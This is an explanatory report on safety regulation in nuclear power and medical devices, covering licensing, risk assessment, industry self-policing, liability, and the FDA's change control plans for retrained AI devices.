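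Engineers can avoid part of the problem by pairing a neural network with a conventional program that checks its output and takes control if the output looks unsafe. An error by the network then need not be catastrophic, and the hardest certification work is on the conventional program. This works only if engineers can specify in advance which outputs are unsafe.

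## How does nuclear regulation make operators prove that a plant is safe?

Nuclear regulators mostly license one plant at a time, because the danger depends on local earthquakes, the number of people living nearby and the operator's competence, as well as on the reactor. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can sell hundreds of copies of a design under one type certificate. To run a power reactor in the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The company must show "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. If it fails to do so, the NRC can refuse the licence without having to show that the plant is dangerous.

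Before 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Critics thought the promotion interfered with the regulation, so Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to handle only regulation.

### What an application contains

Most American plants got their licences in two steps, under rules from 1956 known as Part 50. The company obtained a construction permit for a preliminary design, built the plant and then applied for an operating licence. It could therefore spend billions before knowing whether it could start the reactor. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, after state and county officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which lets a company settle the design and site in advance and get a single licence to build and operate the plant.

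The main document in either case is the safety analysis report. It describes the site, including earthquake and flood risks and the nearby population, and every system that matters to safety. The applicant must also analyse a set of "design-basis accidents", such as the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, and show that the plant would remain safe even if an important safety component failed at the same time. Some of the criteria are numerical. After a pipe break, the emergency cooling must keep the metal tubes that hold the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter tubes react quickly with steam and turn brittle.

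The company must also submit plans for quality control, training, security and emergencies, and show that it can pay for the work. NRC staff review all this and send back questions, sometimes hundreds. An independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its own opinion, and members of the public can contest the application at a hearing. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing one design for approval.

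The licence lasts up to 40 years, and the company can apply to extend it. It sets detailed operating limits, such as how long the reactor may run with a broken emergency pump before the crew has to shut it down. NRC inspectors work at each plant full-time, and the company has to report serious problems within hours.

### Defence in depth

Nuclear engineers assume that any single safeguard may fail, so they put several between the fuel and the public, an approach called defence in depth. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel encloses the tubes, and in most designs a containment building of steel and concrete encloses the vessel. Conservative design is meant to prevent faults, emergency systems to stop a fault from damaging the fuel, and evacuation plans to protect people if everything else fails.

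At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactive material reached the public. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and a tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and most of the switchgear. Like Three Mile Island, the plant had many layers of protection, but the tsunami disabled several of them at once. Three reactors melted down and their containments leaked.

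### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, produced the first full estimate of how likely all the safety layers in a commercial reactor are to fail, which counting the layers cannot show. The method is now called probabilistic risk assessment. The estimate suggested that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. In the Three Mile Island accident four years later, operators made a small leak worse.

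An analyst starts with an event that could begin an accident and works out what else would have to fail before the fuel melted. A fault tree then breaks each failure down into its causes. If several independent failures must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, as with an aircraft's duplicate computers. If any one failure would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small.

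Suppose that a plant loses its connection to the grid three times in 100 years. Two diesel generators can run the cooling pumps, and each has a 2% chance of failing when needed. If both fail, batteries and a steam-driven pump cool the fuel for some hours, and there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power in time. (These are invented numbers of roughly realistic size.) The chance of core damage in a year is

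0.03 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.0000012

or about one in 830,000. But this treats the generators as independent. Suppose that one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or the same mistake by the same mechanic. The chance of losing both is then

(0.019 × 0.019) + 0.001 = 0.00136

The chance of core damage more than triples, to about one in 245,000 a year. Shared causes now account for nearly three-quarters of the risk, so a third generator of the same type would help much less than the first calculation implies.

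A flood that disables both generators and cuts off the grid might also occur once in 2,000 years. If the crew fails to restore power in time in half of these floods, the floods would cause core damage once in 4,000 years, about 60 times as often as everything in the previous calculation. An analyst who left out the flood would miss almost all of the risk, however precise the rest of the calculation was. In 2008 staff at Fukushima's owner calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far above the plant's defences. The company asked for more study and had built nothing in response by 2011.

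A real assessment covers thousands of sequences. The figures for pumps and generators are based on decades of records, but the figures for extreme floods and earthquakes depend partly on judgement. Nuclear analysts also estimate how often operators will make mistakes, which the FAA considers infeasible for pilots. These estimates are rough, but leaving them out would mean assuming that operators never make mistakes.

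### Where the one-in-10,000 goal comes from

To judge a calculated risk, regulators need to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 1986 the NRC's commissioners adopted safety goals that compare the risk from a plant with the other risks its neighbours face. For someone living within about a mile, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, these accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer.

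About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore allow a nuclear plant to cause one sudden death a year for every two million people exposed, and one cancer death for every 500,000.

Checking a plant against these figures means modelling the wind, the evacuation and the effects of radiation, so the NRC uses simpler substitutes. Damage to the core should happen less than about once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A large release of radioactive material, before people nearby have had time to leave, should happen less than about once in 100,000. NRC staff have estimated that such a release would give a person close to the plant roughly a 3% chance of dying quickly:

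(1 in 100,000) × 0.03 = about 1 in 3.3 million

This is safely below the goal's limit of one in two million. The 1986 statement had suggested a limit of one in a million for large releases, but the NRC dropped it after staff found that it was much stricter than the health goals required.

These are goals rather than legal limits, so a plant can miss one and keep its licence, although the NRC will ask why. They are also less reassuring for the whole industry than for one plant, because with about 95 American reactors, a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor per year means a damaged core roughly once a century.

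Experience has been worse than the goal. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The sample is tiny, the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause, and no Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design. Even so, this record is a reason to doubt much lower calculated figures.

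### The British safety case

Britain leaves more of the reasoning to the operator. Parliament required nuclear site licences from 1959, two years after a fire at the Windscale reactor spread radioactive material across northern England. The modern licence has 36 standard conditions, most of which require the operator to make and follow adequate arrangements for a particular purpose. One condition concerns the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. The regulator publishes the principles it uses to judge the argument but prescribes much less of the engineering than the NRC does.

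Other dangerous industries copied the safety case. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that every offshore installation have one. Kierans and colleagues and others now want to adapt the method to AI.

People can also write a safety case without properly examining whether the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod at considerable expense. An official review found that the safety case was full of errors and concluded that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years.

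British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal established the meaning of this phrase in a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported section of roadway collapsed. It held that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 applied the duty to nearly all employers and made an accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

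American law demands less of plants that already have a licence. Unless a change is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC can usually order it only if it would make the plant substantially safer and the benefit justifies the cost. This can affect which safety equipment plants must install. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* describes filters that remove radioactive material from gas vented from an overpressurised containment. European regulators began to require them after Three Mile Island, but American and Japanese regulators did not. Unfiltered gas from Fukushima contaminated land and forced about 100,000 people to move for years. NRC staff then recommended filters for some American reactors, at an estimated $15 million to $20 million each, but the commissioners decided not to require them.

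A rough calculation shows why reasonable people might disagree. Take a plant with 20 years left to run and a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a meltdown. If a filter would prevent $10 billion of damage in each meltdown, its expected benefit is

20 × 0.0001 × $10 billion = $20 million

A $20 million filter only just breaks even, so an American regulator could decide either way, while the British test would require the operator to fit it. But if the risk assessment puts the chance of a meltdown at one in 100,000, the benefit is only $2 million. The filter then costs ten times its benefit, which even a British regulator might accept as grossly disproportionate. The decision therefore depends heavily on the risk estimate, which the operator's own analysts usually produce.

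The British duty sets no clear limit on precautions, so nervous companies and inspectors can keep adding them. In November 2025 a taskforce commissioned by the British government complained that the system had become too cautious and was making nuclear power needlessly expensive.

### How operators came to police one another

Before Three Mile Island, American utilities tended to treat compliance with NRC rules as proof of safety. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised this attitude and recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year.

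INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and operators from other companies, who spend a couple of weeks watching crews at work and can recognise sloppy practice that an outsider might miss. In about 2011, INPO had 104 reactors to cover, on 66 sites belonging to 26 utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but the chief executives of all the utilities learn how each plant did at an annual meeting, where an executive with a poor grade has to face peers whose businesses the plant is endangering.

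The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants themselves, also charges less for plants with good grades. It insures only INPO members, so a company that left INPO in protest at its grade would lose this insurance.

The best-known study of this arrangement is *Hostages of Each Other* by Joseph Rees, a political scientist who conducted well over 100 interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards. Each company had a selfish reason to care how well the others maintained their plants, since another meltdown anywhere might close them all.

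But fear of a shared disaster was not enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then gave the owner's board a damning assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. Other utilities could embarrass a bad operator but had no power to close its plant. Their advice was hard to ignore because the NRC might close it.

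*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a sharp fall in serious incidents, such as partial core melts, as evidence that INPO made the industry safer. But American power reactors had so few of these incidents before 1979 that their absence since is weak evidence. Emergency shutdowns, which are common enough to show a trend, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. However, the NRC was tightening its rules over the same period, and the companies had commercial reasons to keep their plants running. Nobody has found a convincing way to separate INPO's effect from the effects of these other two factors.

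The main objection to INPO is its secrecy. Confidentiality encourages staff to be frank, but it means the public can't tell whether the inspections are any good. Greenpeace opposed a similar body for the oil industry on these grounds and cited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor vessel's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had prevented it, and the NRC had let the owner delay the inspection that found the hole.

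### Do profit-seeking owners cut corners?

For decades, regulated utilities owned all American power reactors and could pass most of their costs on to customers. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

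Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the sales to test this. She compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new NRC rule, should then cancel out. She also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology. Her safety measures included fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious NRC enforcement actions and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction.

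Safety improved at the sold plants relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the direction of the effect is the same across several versions of the analysis. The sold plants also ran more, with output up by about 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year across the industry. Hausman thinks safety and output rose together because good maintenance prevents both accidents and lost sales. A nuclear plant is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner loses a great deal of money every day it stands idle.

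This is good evidence against the view that competition always erodes safety. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because none occurred and Hausman had to assume that small and large incidents rise and fall together. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that will shut down an unsafe plant, because otherwise running a worn-out reactor might be the profitable choice. An owner that expected to close a plant soon would also have less future income to protect.

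### Who pays for an accident?

Even a careful owner cannot cover the cost of a full-scale disaster. Congress dealt with this in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry has to pay and requires it to arrange the money in advance. Congress conceded this limit because, as Trout notes, insurers and operators had made clear they would not go ahead without government backing.

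The Act now provides accident compensation in two layers. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of liability insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, operators must contribute up to about $166 million for every large reactor in the country, in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. With 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion, up from about $660 million in Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987). In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

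The operator owes nothing for losses above the limit, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. The insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident, well below the limit. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

The pool can provide victims with more compensation than most single companies could, and it gives utilities another reason to watch one another. But it does little to reward care directly. Trout points out that the owner of the worst reactor would contribute essentially the same amount as the owner of the best. By the reasoning in Shavell's model, an industry liable for only $16 billion of a $100 billion loss would spend too little on safety if liability were its only incentive. Congress could accept this weakness because it also required reactors to be licensed.

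### What has regulation cost?

The main criticism of nuclear regulation is that it made plants too expensive to build. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy economist Charles Komanoff calculated that the cost per kilowatt of new American nuclear capacity rose 142% after inflation between the end of 1971 and the end of 1978. He attributed much of this increase to tighter safety requirements. But he thought regulators had a sound reason for tightening them, because a country with ten times as many reactors needs each one to be ten times safer to keep the total risk the same.

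*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that construction costs rose steeply in the United States, especially for plants being built at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, but fell in South Korea, which built similar designs repeatedly. This suggests that high costs are avoidable. Critics replied that the figures left out interest during construction, which is a large part of the cost of a delayed plant, and that outsiders could not check the Korean numbers.

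The most careful study of why nuclear plants became more expensive to build is *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Eash-Gates and colleagues. Indirect expenses such as supervising labour accounted for over half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The containment building exists purely for safety, and its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explain only part of that rise. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

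These results may understate the cost of regulation. If a new rule forces engineers to redesign a half-built plant while its workers wait, the cost may appear in the accounts as supervision or low productivity. The share due to regulation is therefore uncertain, but probably larger than the cost of the equipment that the rules specify.

But licensing can't be the whole problem. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC granted combined licences for 14 large reactors. Companies have finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, about seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The builders had started with an incomplete design, and their main contractor went bankrupt. Owners of most of the other reactors never began serious construction, largely because gas was cheap and electricity demand was flat.

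Regulators may also have overlooked deaths from the power sources used in place of nuclear. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, mainly through air pollution. A rule that makes a reactor slightly safer may cause more deaths than it prevents if it leads a utility to burn coal instead, and a nuclear regulator has no reason to notice because those deaths are outside its remit.

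### Rewriting the rules

Both parties in Congress now accept some version of this criticism. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the cost, and adds "facilitating nuclear power" to the agency's mission.

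Under the order, the NRC has to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on any extension within a year. It can pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault, and a cap on its hourly fees is supposed to enforce them. The order also called for a complete rewrite of the agency's regulations by 23 November 2026, but the NRC missed that date. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had already told Reuters that the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

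One of the new rules, Part 53, began with a 2019 law and took effect in April 2026. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes it as an optional route to a licence, with more performance standards and fewer prescriptive ones. The older rules assume a reactor cooled by ordinary water, and NRC (2026) expects that designers of other types will not need to seek exemptions under Part 53.

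In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use test results from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their plant differs from the one tested. Another October rule sets timetables for contested hearings, which used to take years. Most should now finish in about a year and the simplest in six months, partly because they will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Both rules remove delay without lowering the standard a plant must meet.

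Other changes affect how safe plants must be or how their safety is checked. A rule announced in November limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to significant safety issues, such as those raised by novel designs. This saves experts from reviewing routine matters, but someone must recognise in advance which matters are routine. The NRC has also proposed to stop requiring operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", the closest American equivalent to the British duty. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the maximum doses would stay the same, with stricter precautions as exposure approached them. Operators well below the maximum would have less obligation to reduce exposure further. Whether that harms anyone depends on whether very small doses cause cancer, which is hard to establish because any effect would be too small to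 distinguish from ordinary cancer rates.

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a further proposal, 553 pages long, for a broad overhaul of reactor licensing. Faster licensing has already begun. The permit the NRC announced for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor was its third of the year for an advanced design (NRC, 2026).

The sharpest dispute is over the regulator's independence. The NRC must now submit its rules to the White House before issuing them, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that the president's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency. Nieh rejected this, saying that the NRC still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's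 *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* welcomed many of the changes but asked the NRC to publish its staff's advice and the commissioners' votes, so that outsiders could see who made each decision.

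## How does medical device law match scrutiny to risk and handle software that changes?

Until 1976, American companies could sell most medical devices without first showing anyone that they were safe, although running a power reactor had required a federal licence since the nuclear industry's first years. In 1971, the drug company A. H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that doctors place in the womb. Robins advertised a pregnancy rate of 1.1% a year, but later research found 4.7%. The string used to remove the device could draw bacteria up into the womb, so women who became pregnant risked severe infection and death. Robins stopped selling it in 1974, months after learning of the dangers. By then, about 2.2 million American women had received one. Injury claims drove the company into bankruptcy in 1985.

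The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been approving new drugs for decades, but Congress had considered device bills for years without passing one. Tarver (2026) writes in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* that concern about the Dalkon Shield spurred interest in legislation. In 1970 a government study group, the Cooper Committee, had already proposed sorting devices into three classes by how much regulation each needed, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 adopted that idea.

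Class I covers simple products such as bandages. Their makers must register with the FDA, label products honestly and follow basic rules on manufacturing, but most of these products need no review before sale. Class II covers devices such as infusion pumps and most software that reads medical scans. These must also meet "special controls", such as a particular test or a warning on the label. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers and heart valves.

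### Three routes to market

Most devices that need a review go through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. In 2017 it accounted for 3,173 devices, or 82% of those the FDA cleared or approved. The maker picks a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kind of safety question. A 510(k) review seldom requires a clinical trial. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full approval.

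The ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball and a metal socket, shows how little evidence this route may require. The FDA cleared it in 2005 because it resembled earlier hips, and its maker, DePuy, did not have to test it in patients first. The metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. By 2010, records from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years, and DePuy recalled the hip after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Hips of this type were officially in class III, but the FDA allowed them through the 510(k) route until 2016, when it began requiring full approval.

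Full approval, called premarket approval or PMA, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, usually from a clinical trial. Edwards Lifesciences used this route for the Sapien, a heart valve that doctors can insert through an artery. The company ran a trial of 358 patients too ill for open-heart surgery. After a year, 31% of those who got the valve had died, compared with 51% of those with standard care, although the valve caused more strokes. The FDA approved the valve in November 2011.

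A new device with no predicate used to fall into class III automatically, however low its risk. In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route, which lets the FDA put a novel device of low or moderate risk into class I or II and write special controls for it. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later makers can use the device as a predicate. Fibresolve, a program that looks for signs of a lung-scarring disease in CT scans, came to market this way in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program detected 34 of 83 patients who had the disease and wrongly flagged 29 of 217 who did not. Doctors use it alongside other evidence before deciding on an invasive test such as a lung biopsy, though it would be a poor screening test.

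### Does the similarity route let dangerous devices through?

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious harm or death. It found that 71% of the devices had come through 510(k) and 19% through full approval. Because 510(k) devices made up an even larger share of those entering the market, these figures don't show that a 510(k) device was more likely to be recalled than a fully approved one.

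Studies disagree on whether cleared or approved devices are recalled more often. Among orthopaedic devices that reached the market between 1992 and 2012, those cleared through 510(k) were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as those with full approval. But Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that among devices of every kind from 2008 to 2017, about 27% of approved devices and 11% of cleared ones were recalled. Approved devices are more dangerous when they fail, so companies and the FDA watch them more closely. A recall can also mean anything from surgery to a corrected label. Recall rates are therefore weak evidence of which route is better at screening out bad devices.

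Comparing devices within the 510(k) route is more informative. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been subject to the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. This fits the main criticism of the route, that a chain of comparisons can pass on a flaw nobody tested for. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that 510(k) generally assesses similarity rather than safety, and recommended replacing it. The FDA kept it but has since stopped makers from using many older devices as predicates.

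### Europe's private inspectors

The European Union also classifies devices by risk, but no government agency approves most of them. Instead, all but the simplest devices are checked against EU law by a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that a national government has authorised to do this. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, and can sell the device throughout the EU if it passes. If a maker follows officially recognised standards, its device is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover.

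This system is often faster. European patients could get the Sapien valve in 2007, four years before most Americans, and the wait mattered a great deal for people with a 51% chance of dying within a year. However, notified bodies compete for customers, so a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* made up a metal hip implant with the same flaws as the ASR and found a notified body willing to certify it.

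The worst known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that supplied breast implants to about 300,000 women. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. From 2001 PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 but always announced their visits, so staff had time to hide the evidence. TÜV did not test the implants or examine the company's purchasing records. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants had ruptured, and PIP's founder went to prison.

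The law had given TÜV little reason to look harder. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless something suggested that a device might not comply, though French courts still found TÜV negligent. A government inspector who announced every visit might also have missed such a determined fraud. Rules in force since 2021 require a surprise inspection at least once every five years and set stricter conditions for becoming a notified body. So few organisations qualified at first that the EU had to postpone its deadlines for recertifying older devices.

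Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) compared 309 new devices by where they first reached the market. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27% of those introduced first in Europe and 14% of those introduced first in the United States. After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers estimated that the risk was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first group. Makers may have taken their riskier products to Europe first, which would explain part of the gap but would still mean that European patients were the first to use them.

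### What testing costs

In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared approval times for the first device of a given type with those for later entrants. First entrants waited 7.2 months (34%) longer. Stern estimates that a delay this long adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The delay also gives companies a reason to let someone else go first, and small firms were less likely to be pioneers.

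Approval times fell once the FDA published clear guidelines on what evidence it wanted, which suggests that much of the delay came from companies and reviewers having to work this out themselves. The novelty of the technology contributed little. A regulator could therefore reduce the burden on pioneers by publishing its expectations earlier, without accepting weaker evidence.

Less testing gets devices to patients sooner, but doctors then know less about which ones work. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied this trade-off in coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. European hospitals got new stents earlier and had more to choose from, but their doctors had to learn from experience which ones were good, while American doctors had trial results from the start. Grennan and Town modeled how doctors learn about quality to estimate what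 patients and manufacturers would gain or lose from more testing. They concluded that American requirements were close to the best level and that Europe would have benefited from more testing. These results apply to stents between 2004 and 2013, a case where trials reveal a lot about quality, and may not hold for other devices.

*Regulating the Innovators*, by the economist Parker Rogers, studies types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class. Innovation increased compared with similar types that were not moved, while injuries and deaths did not measurably rise and, for some types, fell. Rogers suggests that companies took more care because they were easier to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full approval protects a maker from most injury suits under state law, but makers of devices cleared through 510(k) have no such general protection. The FDA presumably chose devices it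 already believed to be safe, so the result does not show that moving pacemakers to class II would be harmless.

### The Therac-25 and the rules for software

Accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, helped show why regulators needed to look at how companies write software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains what went wrong.

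The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. Earlier models had mechanical locks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on software. In Texas in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets and did not register changes made during that time, so it delivered the wrong beam. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Operators saw minor faults many times a day, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

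The Therac-25 maker's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no apparent basis for the number. An earlier model contained the same programming mistake, but its mechanical locks had kept the mistake from hurting anyone. The FDA had let the Therac-25 onto the market because it was similar to those earlier machines, even though it lacked the locks that made them safe. Correcting the mistake would not have prevented a 1987 overdose in Washington state, which happened because a counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software then skipped a safety check.

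Testing may miss the one keystroke or the one pass in 256 that causes harm, so later standards regulate how companies develop software as well as how it performs. Three international standards, all largely management-based, now provide most of the detail for medical devices.

ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, requires the maker to list the ways a device could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduce the risks it considers unacceptable. The maker should first try to remove the hazard through design, then add safeguards such as alarms, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. IEC 62304, the standard for software, requires more work when failure would do more harm, as DO-178C does in aviation. Its three levels cover software that could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. The first edition, from 2006, required makers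 to assume that the software would fail, so they could not lower the level by citing a made-up probability of failure like the one used for the Therac-25.

ISO 13485 covers a company's quality system, including how it controls designs, chooses suppliers and handles complaints. The FDA had its own rules on this for decades, but since 2 February 2026 its regulation has incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 by reference. A company that sells in several countries can now base its quality system on much the same text in each. The FDA also recognises the other two standards, and following them is the easiest way to satisfy a reviewer, but a maker may use another method.

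### Cybersecurity duties

The 1976 law and the early software standards were written without deliberate attacks on devices in mind. In 2017 the FDA announced that about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed a software update because a nearby attacker could have drained the battery or changed the patient's heartbeat. There was no sign that anyone had done so.

In December 2022 Congress added cybersecurity duties for any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker's application must include a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, including a way for outside researchers to report them. The maker must issue security updates on a regular schedule, and must fix critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must also give the FDA a list of the device's software components, including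 open-source ones. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the maker can quickly check which of its products contain it.

The FDA can refuse to review an application that lacks this material, which makes the duty easier to enforce than a promise to keep devices secure. But the duty applies only to makers that submit an application. Hospitals often keep equipment for ten years or more, so many older connected devices will stay in use without these protections.

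### Approving changes in advance

A security update usually leaves the device doing the same job, but retraining an AI system may change its medical decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new application, which gives AI developers a reason to leave a program alone even when they have the data to improve it.

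The 2022 law offers a way round this, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA approves them along with the device. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) gives the example of a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker hopes to reduce false alarms by retraining the program on more data.

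Its plan has three parts. A description of modifications specifies what will change. Here, the new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its detection rate for real emergencies may not fall more than a stated margin below the original's. A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it on patients who were not in the training data, and tell users about the change. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the tests will control those risks.

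The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. If it accepts the device but not the plan, it can authorise the device alone. Once it has authorised both, the maker can retrain the monitor, run the agreed tests and, if the new version passes, release it without asking the FDA again. The maker also updates the labelling and keeps records. If the new version fails, or the maker has to depart from the agreed method, the maker will probably need to submit a new application. Selling the changed device without one would generally be illegal.

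The maker also can't use the plan to give the device a different purpose. If the retrained monitor turned out to predict emergencies before they begin, the maker would need a new application to advertise that ability, because the FDA never reviewed any tests of it. A company whose software helps doctors assess skin lesions could not use its plan to sell a version to patients, even if the software were nearly identical, because patients are more likely than doctors to misunderstand the result.

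One real update is the second version of Fibresolve, which adds a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for the maker, report results for both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 37 of the 83 people with the disease, three more than the original, and wrongly flagged three fewer of the others. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original, detecting more than 30% of people with the disease and wrongly flagging fewer than 20% of the others. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure. It met all of these requirements.

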